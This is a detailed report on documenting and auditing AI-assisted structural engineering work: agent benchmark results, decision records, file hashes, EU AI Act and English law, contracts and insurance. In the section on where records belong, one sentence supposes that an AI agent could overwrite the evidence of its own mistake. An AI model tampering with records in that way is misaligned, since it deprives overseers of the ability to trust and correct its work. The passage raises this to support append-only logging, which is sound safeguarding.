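Qin and colleagues tested this approach on 150 invented scenarios. Fifty were complete written requests, for example to analyse a described frame. Another 50 had missing, conflicting or impossible information, and the last 50 required the agent to rebuild a model from an image or a CAD file. Nine language models attempted the written scenarios, and six systems attempted the images and CAD files. They made three attempts at each scenario under each set of conditions, for a total of 4,950 scored attempts. An attempt succeeded only if it met every requirement of its scenario.

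The nine models attempted the complete written requests in two ways. In the automatic mode, the agent could choose specialised instructions for, say, steel frames or trusses. In the generic mode, it had only general structural instructions and the requested type of analysis. The table shows how many attempts got through each stage:

| Evidence | Automatic | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| A structural model exists | 93.7% | 87.0% |
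| The analysis ran and returned results | 92.3% | 63.4% |
| The model matches the reference | 84.1% | 25.0% |
| The calculated forces and movements also match | 83.6% | 24.4% |
| Everything required is correct | 82.9% | 22.0% |

In the generic column, 1,175 of 1,350 attempts had a model on file, but 838 of those models (71 percent) did not match the reference. An auditor who checked only that each calculation had a model attached would have passed all 838. The matching test allowed load values to differ by 5 percent, so it would have caught a load of 60 in place of 80.

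It may also have failed some good structural models, because two engineers can divide the same frame into different elements and both be right. The two modes also differed in several ways, including their instructions and checks, so the 61-point gap does not show that keeping records makes an agent more accurate. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, did about as well as StructureClaw when both had the same engineering tools and used the language model GLM-5.2 (96.7 against 97.3 percent), though OpenClaw took nearly twice as long.

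The success rate was 82.6 percent on the scenarios with faulty information and 53.2 percent on the images and CAD files. For the faulty requests, Qin and colleagues did not count a missing analysis as a success on its own, since the agent might have crashed. They also required evidence that the agent had asked for the missing information or explained why it stopped. Construction records need the same distinction, because a list of clashes is empty both when the tool finds no clashes and when it cannot open a sheet.

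According to Qin and colleagues, these traces can establish that the solver ran on a certain model, but they do not reveal unrecorded reasoning or prove that the engineering is right. In the beam record, the load would still have been wrong even though every automatic entry would have been accurate.

### Why a product name does not identify a model

A later reader cannot tell from an entry such as "BeamDraft" which model produced the calculation, because the supplier can change the model behind that name overnight. In the StructureClaw results, success with the same workbench and written requests ranged from 50.0 percent with MiniMax-M3 to 97.3 percent with GLM-5.2. A model that is good at one task can also be poor at another. Kimi-K2.6 came second of nine on the faulty requests, with 88.7 percent, but last of six on the images and CAD files, with 13.3 percent.

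Common templates still record only which AI product was used. The contract label suggested in Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026) has a space for the name of the AI tool, and the log in AIA's *Sample Firm AI Policy* has a column headed "Tool used". Both would be more useful with a separate field for the model version.

An AI tool's version does not fully describe it. In TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, a company founder argues that a firm also needs a record of the approved configuration, the prompt templates, the sources the tool searches and every later change. A small design office using someone else's software may struggle to record all of this, but it can at least save its own templates and settings.

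Using the exact same version of a model also doesn't guarantee the same output twice. Qin and colleagues set the temperature of the main models to zero, which should make their answers as predictable as possible. Even so, in the automatic mode, 26.9 percent of the combinations of model and written request succeeded on some of the three attempts and failed on others. Rerunning a model is also difficult once its supplier has withdrawn it, so the firm has to save the output itself.

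Some suppliers will not disclose the model version at all. A firm can then do several things:

- Ask for it in writing, along with notice of future changes, and keep the reply.
- Write "version not disclosed" in the record, with the product's release number and the exact time and time zone of use. The supplier may be able to identify the model from these later.
- Run the same set of problems every week, such as 20 past beams with known answers. If the results shift noticeably, the tool may have changed. If they do not, it may still have changed in ways the 20 beams don't reveal.
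- Enter the missing information as a risk. Pullinger and Rowlands require this of RICS firms when a supplier provides little or no information, although their minimum list of questions for suppliers does not include the model version.

If the model version is hidden and the designer can't say which model she used, the checker can't confirm that the checker's own AI tool runs on a different one. The checker should then work without a language model on any decision that requires an independent check.

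### Three shorter records

Published guidance for surveyors and architects proposes much shorter records than the one for the beam. The RICS standard focuses on the surveyor's judgment. For an output with a material impact, the surveyor must write down:

- the assumptions made
- the main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could lessen it
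- the effect on overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably be used for its purpose

A named, suitably qualified surveyor must prepare this decision or supervise its preparation, and must accept responsibility for using the output. If a client asks, the firm must be able to provide written information about these decisions.

The standard's system register is separate and includes the dates of first use and next review. Before the first use, the firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool, although a standing policy can cover repeated tasks. The *Artificial intelligence implementation checklist*, which is for structural engineering firms, adds hardware and licences to the inventory and recommends version control for datasets. Under the checklist, firms should also plan for retiring a tool when a standard such as a Eurocode changes.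 A register can support this if it lists the code editions that each tool uses.

Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* proposes that architects keep a record as the work proceeds, with five items: contribution, test, source, verifier and result. In its example, nobody was assigned to trace a cited fire-resistance provision to the adopted code, and the provision did not exist. An empty "source" field would have exposed the missing check before the architect sealed the drawings.

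AIA's log is the shortest. It has one row for each significant use, with the date, project, purpose, tool, risk tier and reviewer.

| | RICS reliability decision | *Reasonable Control*'s five items | AIA's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Not a required item | Contribution | Purpose |
| What someone compared with what | Not a required item | Test and source | Not included |
| Doubts and assumptions | Required | Not a separate item | Not included |
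| Who was responsible | Named surveyor | Verifier | Reviewer |
| Outcome | Whether the output is usable | Result | Not included |

The five items would suit the transfer beam best. The entry "AI drafted the calculation; load compared; structural plans revision C; H. Novak; 80 kN/m, not 60, corrected" fits on one line and gives a later engineer most of what she needs, but it omits that the old load schedule caused the error.

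A surveyor following RICS might also have found the error by writing down the assumption that the load schedule was current, but the RICS form would not have required anyone to check the schedule. The form is most useful for judgments that have no single source to check against, such as an AI-drafted opinion on why a balcony has cracked. A firm could reasonably record the five items in every case and add the surveyor's doubts and assumptions for opinions.

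The standard also has a rule that may discourage honest records. If a surveyor concludes that an output can't reasonably be used for its intended purpose, she must tell the client so in writing, with her reasons or a summary of them. Read literally, the rule would cover even a bad first draft that she threw away. A busy surveyor could avoid writing to the client by not recording that she rejected the draft. The rule would make more sense if it applied only when the rejection affects what the client receives.

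None of these records proves the work was good. *Reasonable Control* says that its method offers no safe harbour from liability, and that a missing record doesn't prove that no review took place. Without the record, though, the firm has to rely on people's memories.

### What a hash can and cannot prove

A record is much less useful if someone could have altered it after an accident. Firms can guard against this with the same file fingerprints, or hashes, that tie an approval to an exact drawing. SHA-256 is a common function for producing them.

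*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. A language model chose which step to run next, and conventional programs did the calculations. The system saved logs of its messages, the input files for each solver, and a *manifest* listing files and their SHA-256 hashes.

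In August 2026, the team reported that the foundation had received Approval in Principle from the China Classification Society, an independent body that assesses ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the design's rationale and stability, then about its strength and fatigue life, and finally about its moorings and behaviour in extreme seas. Yu and colleagues say they could trace each question to the exact computational step that produced the result, and that this made their replies substantially faster. They give no response times and no comparison with a project that lacked such records, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

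The approval covers only the concept, and detailed design is still to come. The team also revised the design in response to the questions. Those revisions need their own fingerprints, because the original manifest does not identify the design that the society finally approved.

A matching fingerprint is strong evidence that a file has not changed since someone made the fingerprint, but it doesn't show that the contents are correct. The beam calculations with 60 and 80 kN per metre both have valid fingerprints. A match also doesn't show that anyone read the file, or that the manifest lists every relevant file. If someone leaves out the rejected draft, everything in the manifest will still match. The firm has to keep the file as well as the fingerprint, because the file can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

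A hash also provides little protection if the person who alters the file can replace the hash too. To guard against this, a firm can include in each new entry the hash of the previous one. If someone then changes Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in Tuesday's, so they would have to rewrite every later entry as well. If the firm emails the latest hash to the client each Friday, even a full rewrite would be detectable because it would not match the client's copy. The email also helps establish that the records existed by that date.

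### How much to record

The complete beam record would be absurd for an email about room bookings. The record can follow the same four grades as the sign-off:

| Grade | What a person writes | What the software saves |
|---|---|---|
| No sign-off | Nothing | Its ordinary log, for a short time |
| Author's review | One line with the tool, the purpose and the source compared | The prompt and output |
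| Named approval | The five items, any doubts and the reasons for the decision | The above, plus the model version, settings, files, edits and approval |
| Approval plus independent check | The complete record, with the checker's own calculation | The above, plus all tool calls, retrieved passages and rejected drafts |

AIA's policy similarly requires no project record for low-risk uses, a note for significant medium-risk ones, and documentation of both the use and the review for high-risk ones. The log's stated aim is "traceability, not bureaucracy". If AI appears to have contributed to an error, the policy instructs staff to preserve the prompts, outputs and related files. Some of these may already be gone if the tool deletes its chat history after a month, so it is safer to save them from the start for medium- and high-risk uses.

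The best argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance what will matter. A casual summary of a ground report may turn out to be why someone missed a layer of peat. GitLab's *Own your controls and evidence* recommends capturing evidence continuously because no one can reconstruct what was never recorded. GitLab sells software for managing such work, but the point is fair. Storing text is cheap, and selective records let a firm leave out whatever embarrasses it.

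Complete records take a lot of staff time. If a project team uses AI 40 times a day and each complete record takes 15 minutes, recording every use in full would take 10 hours a day. If 30 of those uses need no record, seven need one line that takes a minute to write, and three need a complete record, the total falls to 52 minutes.

Volume is also a problem for the reader. In automatic mode, StructureClaw processed an average of about 70,000 tokens for each written request. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and 70,000 of them would make roughly 50,000 words of English prose, though much of the text was probably repeated or numerical. At ten requests a day, that would be about half a million words daily. An engineer looking for the origin of one load needs an index to that material, and the decision record provides one.

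Too many records can also hide poor checking. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Question That Determines Everything* tells engineering firms that they will be judged on whether they can prove they followed a reasonable process when a claim arrives. This is good advice, but a firm that takes it too literally may start producing paperwork just to defend against future claims. AI makes that easy, since it can write a convincing review of a calculation that nobody reviewed. GitLab calls the result "compliance slop". A project can limit it by requiring the checker to describe the test and its result in her own words.

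Confidentiality is another reason to limit what goes into the log. A saved prompt may contain a client's prices or the layout of a prison, and copying it into a log creates another place from which it can leak. RICS firms must limit access to confidential data to staff who strictly need it. Before uploading it to an AI system, they must get written consent from the people affected and take reasonable steps to confirm that the risk is acceptable. A firm that sends its logs to an outside AI service for analysis could breach that rule. For sensitive files, the decision record can contain the file name and fingerprint while the file stays in restricted storage.

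Camera systems also raise privacy concerns. Keeping all the footage from a site would record when each worker arrived, rested and went to the toilet every day. To audit the hazard alerts, the contractor needs a short clip of each alert, the supervisor's response and a random sample of scenes without an alert. It should blur faces except in footage of injuries and serious near misses, which it should keep under access rules that the workers know about. Data on how long engineers spend on each approval needs similar limits, and managers should not use it to discipline individuals.

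On balance, the software should record broadly and automatically, keep most records for a short time, and lock those that a safety-critical decision relied on. As with sign-off, a record gets the same grade as whatever depends on it. When an engineer bases a foundation on the ground report summary, the system moves the prompt, the output and the source report into the foundation's record. Law and contracts determine how long that record must be kept.

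### Where the records belong

Most large projects have a *common data environment* (CDE), a shared system where the firms exchange drawings, models and documents. Under ISO 19650, the international standard for managing building information, files move through four states: work in progress, shared, published and archived. AI records fit into this arrangement without a separate system, but they do not all belong in the same place:

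| Record | Location | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, drafts and raw outputs | The design firm's work-in-progress area | The author, checker and approver |
| Decision record | Beside the calculation, with the same number and revision | Everyone who relies on the calculation |
| Tool register | The firm's own system, with the relevant lines copied to the project | The firm, the checker and the client |
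| System logs | Storage where entries can be added but not changed | A few named staff and auditors |

Keeping the decision record beside the calculation lets the contractor's engineer see that someone approved TB-07 for 80 kN per metre, without reading the design firm's prompts. When the calculation moves from work in progress to shared, the CDE can require a decision record with the same revision number before it accepts the file.

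Firms often clear out their work-in-progress areas at the end of a job, so the prompts and drafts for the two higher grades should move to the archive as soon as the approver signs. An AI agent that writes to the CDE also needs an account that can add log entries but can't edit or delete them. Otherwise the agent could overwrite the evidence of its own mistake while correcting a drawing.

The firm that hosts the CDE also has some power over the other firms' evidence. STRUCTURE magazine's *Understanding Developing Issues in Access to Design Data Part 2* discusses a dispute between Trant Engineering and Mott MacDonald over who owned the data in their project's CDE and who could access it. The article argues that they could have settled this at the start of the project. A project team can likewise agree at the start who owns its AI records and who can read them. Each firm should also export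 its own copy every month, with the manifest, so that it can still open the record for TB-07 if another firm closes its account.

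## What law and contracts require

The duty to check AI-assisted design work and keep the evidence comes mostly from building safety law, professional rules and contracts. The European Union's detailed AI law appears not to cover software that designs beams. An engineer who keeps a complete decision record for a transfer beam is probably doing more than any AI law requires of her.

### "High-risk" does not mean safety-critical

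Whether a decision is safety-critical depends on the harm an error could do. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) instead classifies an AI system as *high-risk* if it falls under a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, or a product safety law listed in Annex I, such as the one on lifts. Classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, which is set by the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A contractor or design firm that uses the system is a *deployer*.

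The two ideas overlap only in places:

| Use of AI | Safety-critical? | High-risk? | Basis for the legal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the transfer beam calculation | Yes | Apparently not | Inference from what the annexes omit |
| Rating a bridge's condition from photographs | Yes | Probably not | Inference, with some support from draft guidance |
| Detecting heavy loads on a weak bridge | Yes | Yes | Draft guidance |
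| Assigning crews by workers' punctuality and ratings | Sometimes | Yes | Text of Annex III |
| Stopping an excavator when someone steps behind it | Yes | Possibly | Text of the Act, but machinery law would set the duties |
| Tracking steel deliveries | No | Probably not | Draft guidance on a similar use |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the main duties, but left Annex III unchanged.

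### Buildings and bridges under Annex III

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Samsami reads this as a closed list that leaves out buildings, bridges and tunnels. She adds that "management and operation" does not extend to design or inspection. She seems to be right about structural design, because sizing a beam in an apartment block is not part of managing or operating any of the listed infrastructure.

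Her reading is too broad for bridges in use. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges and quaysides. The Commission treats this as a safety component because, if the system failed, people could be on a bridge when it collapsed without warning. It does not treat predictive maintenance as a safety component, because it regards it as one precaution among several and not essential to safe operation.

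Software that rates a bridge's condition looks more like predictive maintenance, at least while engineers still inspect the bridge and can restrict traffic. If a road authority cut its inspections and relied on the AI's ratings to keep bridges open, the Commission's reasoning would no longer fit. But the legal answer might not change, because the provider's stated purpose could still be maintenance.

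The examples are also only drafts from May 2026 and predate the final amendments. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

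Samsami notes that US federal bridge inspection standards require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. She searched the text and found no mention of AI, automation or drones. An AI system may therefore help to read inspection photographs, but the owner still needs that team leader on site.

### Crew allocation and monitoring

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI that makes decisions affecting the terms of people's work, allocates tasks by their behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and ratings, then assigns the most important shifts to those ranked highest. A contractor's tool that assigned crane crews in this way would almost certainly be high-risk too. The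 Commission excludes a courier's system that looks for labelling and routing errors, because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

Site cameras could count as hazard detection or as evaluation of workers' behaviour, depending on how they are used. An alert that someone is near an unguarded edge, with no name attached, is mainly about the hazard. If the same cameras count each worker's violations and rank the workers for the next job, they evaluate behaviour. A contractor might be able to switch between these uses in a settings menu, so its tool register should list the feature as well as the cameras.

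A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that does only limited work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) sets out four grounds:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting departures from past decision patterns, without replacing human judgment
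- a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching

The provider assesses for itself whether one of the four exemptions applies, but none applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or performance at work. Having a manager approve the crew list doesn't necessarily exempt the system either. In one of the Commission's examples of high-risk recruitment systems, a person formally reviews the results, but the AI's output still heavily influences which candidates advance.

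Samsami also places subcontractor scoring within point 4(b). This makes sense for a self-employed carpenter, and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* confirms that the draft guidelines cover freelancers and independent professionals. It is less convincing for a scaffolding company with 40 employees, because profiling concerns natural persons. A score for the company's late deliveries does not evaluate any individual unless the software builds it from individual workers' records.

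Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Samsami considers it unresolved whether detecting fatigue in an equipment cab is allowed. Recital 18 of the Act largely resolves this, because it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from "emotion" and gives the fatigue of professional drivers as an example. Recitals guide interpretation and are not rules in themselves, but an excavator operator seems close enough to a professional driver for the example to apply. Software that infers an operator's anger would still need the medical or safety exception.

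### Lifts and excavators

Under Article 6(1), AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that is covered by a law in Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes laws on lifts and personal protective equipment but not on buildings or construction products, so Article 6(1) does not make the transfer beam software high-risk.

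The European Union's definition of a safety component now excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but it would count if a fault in it could start the lift while someone was stepping in.

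Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to construction machines, because the Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation into Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If an excavator is of a kind that needs outside assessment, its automatic stop would then have to meet rules on logging and human oversight.

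The amending text lists the parts of the AI Act the Commission must carry over. The list includes the manufacturer's duty to keep logs but not Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers. The contractor who operates the excavator may therefore have no AI-specific duty to keep the machine's logs or assign a trained person to oversee the system, though ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

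### Logging and oversight for high-risk systems

Four articles matter most for the systems that the Act covers in full, such as the crew scheduler:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it |
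| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months |

Article 12 logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For most systems, the article does not require specific fields, such as the prompt or the reviewer's reasons. A crew-scheduling tool might comply with a log that shows only when it ran and when a manager accepted its list.

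Article 14 names automation bias and requires systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it. Article 26 requires those people to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article states how many outputs one person may review, so Samsami's argument that the Act requires a stated review capacity is an inference. A regulator might reach a similar result by finding that a supervisor with two hours to review 288 alerts lacked the necessary support.

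Article 26 also requires an employer deploying a high-risk system at work to tell workers and their representatives before using it. If a contractor deploying such a system has reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, the contractor must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

The six-month rule in Article 26 (European Union, 2024) requires deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the same limit for providers. If a scheduler's logs exist only on its supplier's servers, the contractor may have nothing to keep, and the supplier may delete them after six months. Six months is a minimum, since both must keep logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, but the articles do not specify a number of years.

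These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of a product. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a contractor who buys an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 may still be exempt. It is unclear whether replacing the product's language model would count as a significant change.

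A contractor can also become a provider unintentionally. If it uses a general chatbot to rank workers for the next job, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original supplier must then cooperate and disclose known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so chatbot suppliers have a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

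Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the article has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. An EU engineering firm that uses AI only for beam design must therefore support its engineers in learning about the software, although the Act does not seem to require it to keep the software's logs.

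### England's golden thread

England's main record-keeping duty for tall residential buildings is to keep a "golden thread" of digital safety information, whether or not anyone used AI. During design and construction, the duty covers buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall that contain at least two homes, or that are hospitals or care homes. Once people move in, it covers only the buildings with at least two homes. The duty would apply to the 12-storey block but not to a four-storey school.

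The client must arrange an electronic system for the information before building work starts, and the designers and contractors contribute to it. On completion, the client hands the information to the *accountable person*, usually the building's owner or whoever must repair its common parts. The accountable person then keeps it up to date while the building is occupied.

During design and construction, the golden thread includes the approved plans, a statement of how the design complies with the Building Regulations, the fire and emergency file, the plans for controlling construction and changes, and the record of changes. Later it also includes the accountable person's safety case report, which explains how they manage the risks of fire and structural failure.

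The regulations do not mention AI, prompts or model versions, so the claim that the golden thread must contain AI logs is an interpretation of the law. There is still a good case for including some AI records. The compliance statement has to explain the approach to the design, and if a calculation that AI drafted supports that explanation, a record of who checked the calculation is useful evidence.

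The record of changes has to give the reason for each change and identify the people whose advice the team sought. An AI agent is not a person, so if an agent proposed a new pipe hole in the transfer slab and an engineer agreed, the team could probably comply by naming only the engineer. Someone investigating the slab years later would not learn where the idea came from. Adding the number of the AI decision record to the entry would solve this with almost no extra work.

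The decision record is enough for the golden thread, provided the client also receives an archive copy of the designer's prompts and raw outputs. Putting every prompt into the golden thread would be a mistake, because the people who run the building need to find out what a slab can carry without searching thousands of chat logs.

### What contracts can add

Contracts can fill many of these gaps, but the standard ones mostly don't yet. A Legal 500 article claims that no standard construction template contains terms on responsible AI use or liability for it, but doesn't list the templates its author examined. Two widely used forms, the American Institute of Architects' 2017 general conditions and the British Joint Contracts Tribunal's 2024 design and build contract, do lack an AI clause. Publishers sometimes amend forms between editions, so a team should check the version it is about to sign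 for AI terms.

A contract without an AI clause still covers work done with AI. According to Mondaq, an American design professional must use the skill and care ordinary for similar projects in the same locality, even if the contract doesn't say so. This standard does not require perfection, and it is not yet clear whether routine AI use will change it. A designer who failed to check the loads in a calculation against the drawings could be negligent whether she or an AI wrote the calculation.

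Specific clauses are still useful because they settle questions that the general standard leaves open:

| Subject | Clause that leaves a gap | More useful clause |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | AI is allowed with human oversight | A schedule lists the permitted tasks and tools, and anything else needs written consent |
| Disclosure | Every document with AI content carries a label | The label also gives the decision record's number |
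| Checking | The AI user reviews all output | A named role compares each type of output with a stated source before a stated step |
| Supplier's logs | Logs are available on request | The supplier exports them in a readable format within five working days, and again before the account closes |
| Retention | The parties keep records as the law requires | Each party keeps stated records for a stated number of years after completion |

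Legal 500 recommends banning AI except where an exhibit to the contract authorises it. This is a sensible starting point for drafting calculations. With ordinary office software, however, the ban could put many people on the project in breach as soon as a supplier adds an AI summary feature, so the exhibit needs a general permission for trivial uses. Legal 500 also proposes a label, but if it appears on every document whose spelling an AI corrected, engineers will stop reading it on the documents where it matters.

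The clause on logs has to be in the contract with the software supplier, because a contractor can't rely on the supplier to help keep a promise to the client if the supplier has no matching obligation. The supplier's contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model and forbid it from deleting logs once it hears of an accident. If a small design firm can't get these terms from a large software company, it can export the important records itself on the day it uses them.

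Legal 500's proposed wording would also require the AI user to compensate the other party for losses to the extent that its use of AI caused them, even if the user was not negligent. A design firm should talk to its insurer before agreeing, because professional liability policies commonly exclude promises that exceed the firm's ordinary legal liability.

How much the supplier of a faulty tool would pay is less certain. According to Mondaq, liability for AI errors is unsettled, partly because of software disclaimers and disputes about who chose the tool or supplied the inputs. In one design-defect case it mentions, brought after a worker's death, a court treated the software controlling a robotic production line as a product. A court may not treat a chatbot that misread a load schedule the same way.

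### When each party expects the other to check

Suppose the contractor for the 12-storey block buys an agent that turns sealed drawings into bar schedules. The fabricator uploads the drawings for transfer beam TB-07, and the agent lists four bottom bars instead of five. The software then adds the label the contract requires, a statement that "the AI user" has reviewed the document for errors.

The contractor and the fabricator each think the other is the AI user, because the fabricator ran the tool but the contractor chose it and pays for it. The fabricator also expects the engineer to catch any mistakes when she reviews the schedule. But her contract limits her review to the design concept and leaves quantities to the contractor, and the label marks the schedule as already reviewed.

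Each firm can reasonably read its contract as making another firm responsible for counting the bars, so nobody counts them. With only four bars, the beam is about a sixth weaker than it needs to be. The site inspector may catch the mistake if she checks the steel against the sealed drawing, but not if she checks it against the fabricator's schedule. The connection in the Hyatt walkways was never designed, for much the same reason.

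All three firms' contracts need the same sentence about who reviews the schedule, such as "The fabricator's detailer compares every bar with the sealed drawing, the contractor's engineer checks that comparison, and nobody cuts steel until both have signed the record." A general clause requiring "human review" would not have helped, because all three firms believed a human had reviewed the schedule.

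The other clauses have to agree with that sentence. Legal 500 warns that the party who verifies AI output under the disclosure clause should also be responsible for it under the standard of care and the indemnity. Mondaq notes that the choice of reviewer determines whose warranties cover the errors. If the detailer has to check the bars but the engineer has promised to pay for any mistake, the detailer has less reason to be careful and the engineer has no control over the risk.

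### AI exclusions in insurance

Legal 500 reports that many property and casualty insurers have issued standard AI exclusions for policies renewing on or after 1 January 2026. An exclusion removes a type of loss from the cover. The wordings come largely from Verisk, an American company that drafts policy forms. They are optional, so two contractors who renew on the same day can end up with different cover.

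Verisk's generative AI exclusions apply to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property. One version removes cover for injury and damage. A narrower version affects only claims such as defamation, which matter much less on a building site. General liability policies often already exclude professional design work, so the exclusions probably matter more to contractors than to consulting engineers.

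Engineers rely mostly on professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover. Some insurers have drafted their own AI exclusions for these policies, which can be much broader than Verisk's. According to Mondaq, both types of policy may leave AI incidents uncovered.

Many claims will depend on the policy's definitions. A camera system may count as generative AI if it describes the hazard in words, but may not if it only sounds an alarm. An exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI could cause a dispute over a beam that failed for two reasons, if only one was an AI-drafted load. A record that separates the AI's output from the engineer's edits would help settle that dispute, though not always in the engineer's favour.

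Legal 500 suggests requiring the AI user to confirm in writing whether its insurance policies exclude AI, and to maintain cover without a generative AI exclusion. Maintaining cover matters more for designers because professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the firm did the work. If a client sues in 2036 over a beam designed in 2026, the 2036 policy has to pay, and the 2026 confirmation will not show whether that policy excludes AI. Firms can't be sure that insurers will still sell such cover in ten years, so the contract should at least require the firm to tell the client if it loses that cover.

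### Six months of logs and fifteen years of liability

The *limitation period*, the time within which someone has to bring a claim, is far longer for building defects than the Act's six months. In France, builders, architects and engineers are liable for ten years after the client accepts the building if a defect threatens its solidity or makes it unfit for its purpose. In England, people have 15 years from completion to sue if work on a new home leaves it unfit to live in, or 30 years if the home was completed before 28 June 2022. Ordinary English contract claims generally expire after six years, or 12 if the parties signed the contract as a deed.

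If a log dates from the day the building is finished, the gap is 9.5 years in France and 14.5 in England. Design logs are older than that. Suppose an AI tool drafts the beam calculation in September 2026 and the apartment block is finished in September 2029:

| | France | England |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month log could disappear | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| The limitation period ends | September 2039 | September 2044 |
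| Years without the log | 12.5 | 17.5 |

The AI Act's six-month retention period is only a point of comparison here. The Act is not English law, and even in France it appears not to require any log from a tool that designs beams. How long the log is kept may therefore depend on the supplier's default settings, unless a contract or the firm's own policy sets a period.

The firm should base the retention period on the longest time limit for a likely claim and count it from completion, not from the day someone used the tool. For the English apartment block, this means keeping the decision record, the AI's raw output and the checked calculation until at least late 2044. Keeping them a little longer is sensible, because a claim filed on the last day may take months to reach the designer.

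Most camera footage needs a much shorter retention period, because data protection law does not allow a contractor to keep identifiable images of workers for longer than it needs them. A possible dispute over a beam is a poor reason to keep footage of workers for 15 years.

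## How an AI-influenced decision is explained after an incident

Suppose nobody caught the wrong load in the AI's draft for transfer beam TB-07, and the beam cracks in 2034, five years after the building was finished. The owner asks the design firm why. The firm has kept its files, but the question could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four questions about a cracked beam

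| What the investigator wants | The question for TB-07 | Records that help |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the output | Does the same tool still use 60 kN per metre? | Model version, settings, prompt, files and retrieved passages, plus a system that still runs |
| Reconstruction of events | Who gave the tool what, what came back, and who accepted it? | Inputs, raw output, edits and approvals, with times |
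| A causal account of the failure | Why did the beam crack? | Calculations, drawings of what was built, concrete tests, and the loads on the beam since |
| Justification of the decision | Was it reasonable to approve the beam that day? | The evidence shown to the approver, her tests and her reasons |

Reproducing the tool's output may explain little about what caused an error. If the tool uses the incorrect value of 60 again, the investigator knows that the error is repeatable, but not whether it came from an old load schedule or a misread table.

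The causal account is mostly about concrete, steel and loads, just as the NTSB's account of the Florida footbridge was about a joint that was too weak. It may also include causes unrelated to AI. Because the design load for TB-07 includes safety factors, the beam might stand for years with too little steel and crack only when a tenant stacks floor tiles above it. The load missing from the AI's draft and the weight of the tiles would then both have contributed to the crack.

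Whether an approval was justified depends on what the approver knew and did at the time, not on the outcome, since a failure can follow even a careful approval and fifty years can pass without trouble after a careless one.

Reconstruction is usually the most useful of the four to prepare for, because it needs only records and because both the causal account and the justification rely on it.

### Why a rerun can give a different answer

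Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a tool misreads a certain load schedule in 5 percent of runs, an investigator who runs it 20 times has a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never seeing the error. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that a person typed in the wrong load.

Setting the model's randomness to zero helps but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a computer kept only three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 added from left to right, but 1,010 if the two fours were added first. Real systems keep more figures, but they do billions of additions, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other customers are using it. When two words are almost equally likely,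 a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Qin and colleagues tested structural agents three times on each complete written request. The agents succeeded in 82.9 percent of runs, but only 67.3 percent of model-request pairs succeeded all three times. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 88.7 and 70 percent. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the original run succeeded.

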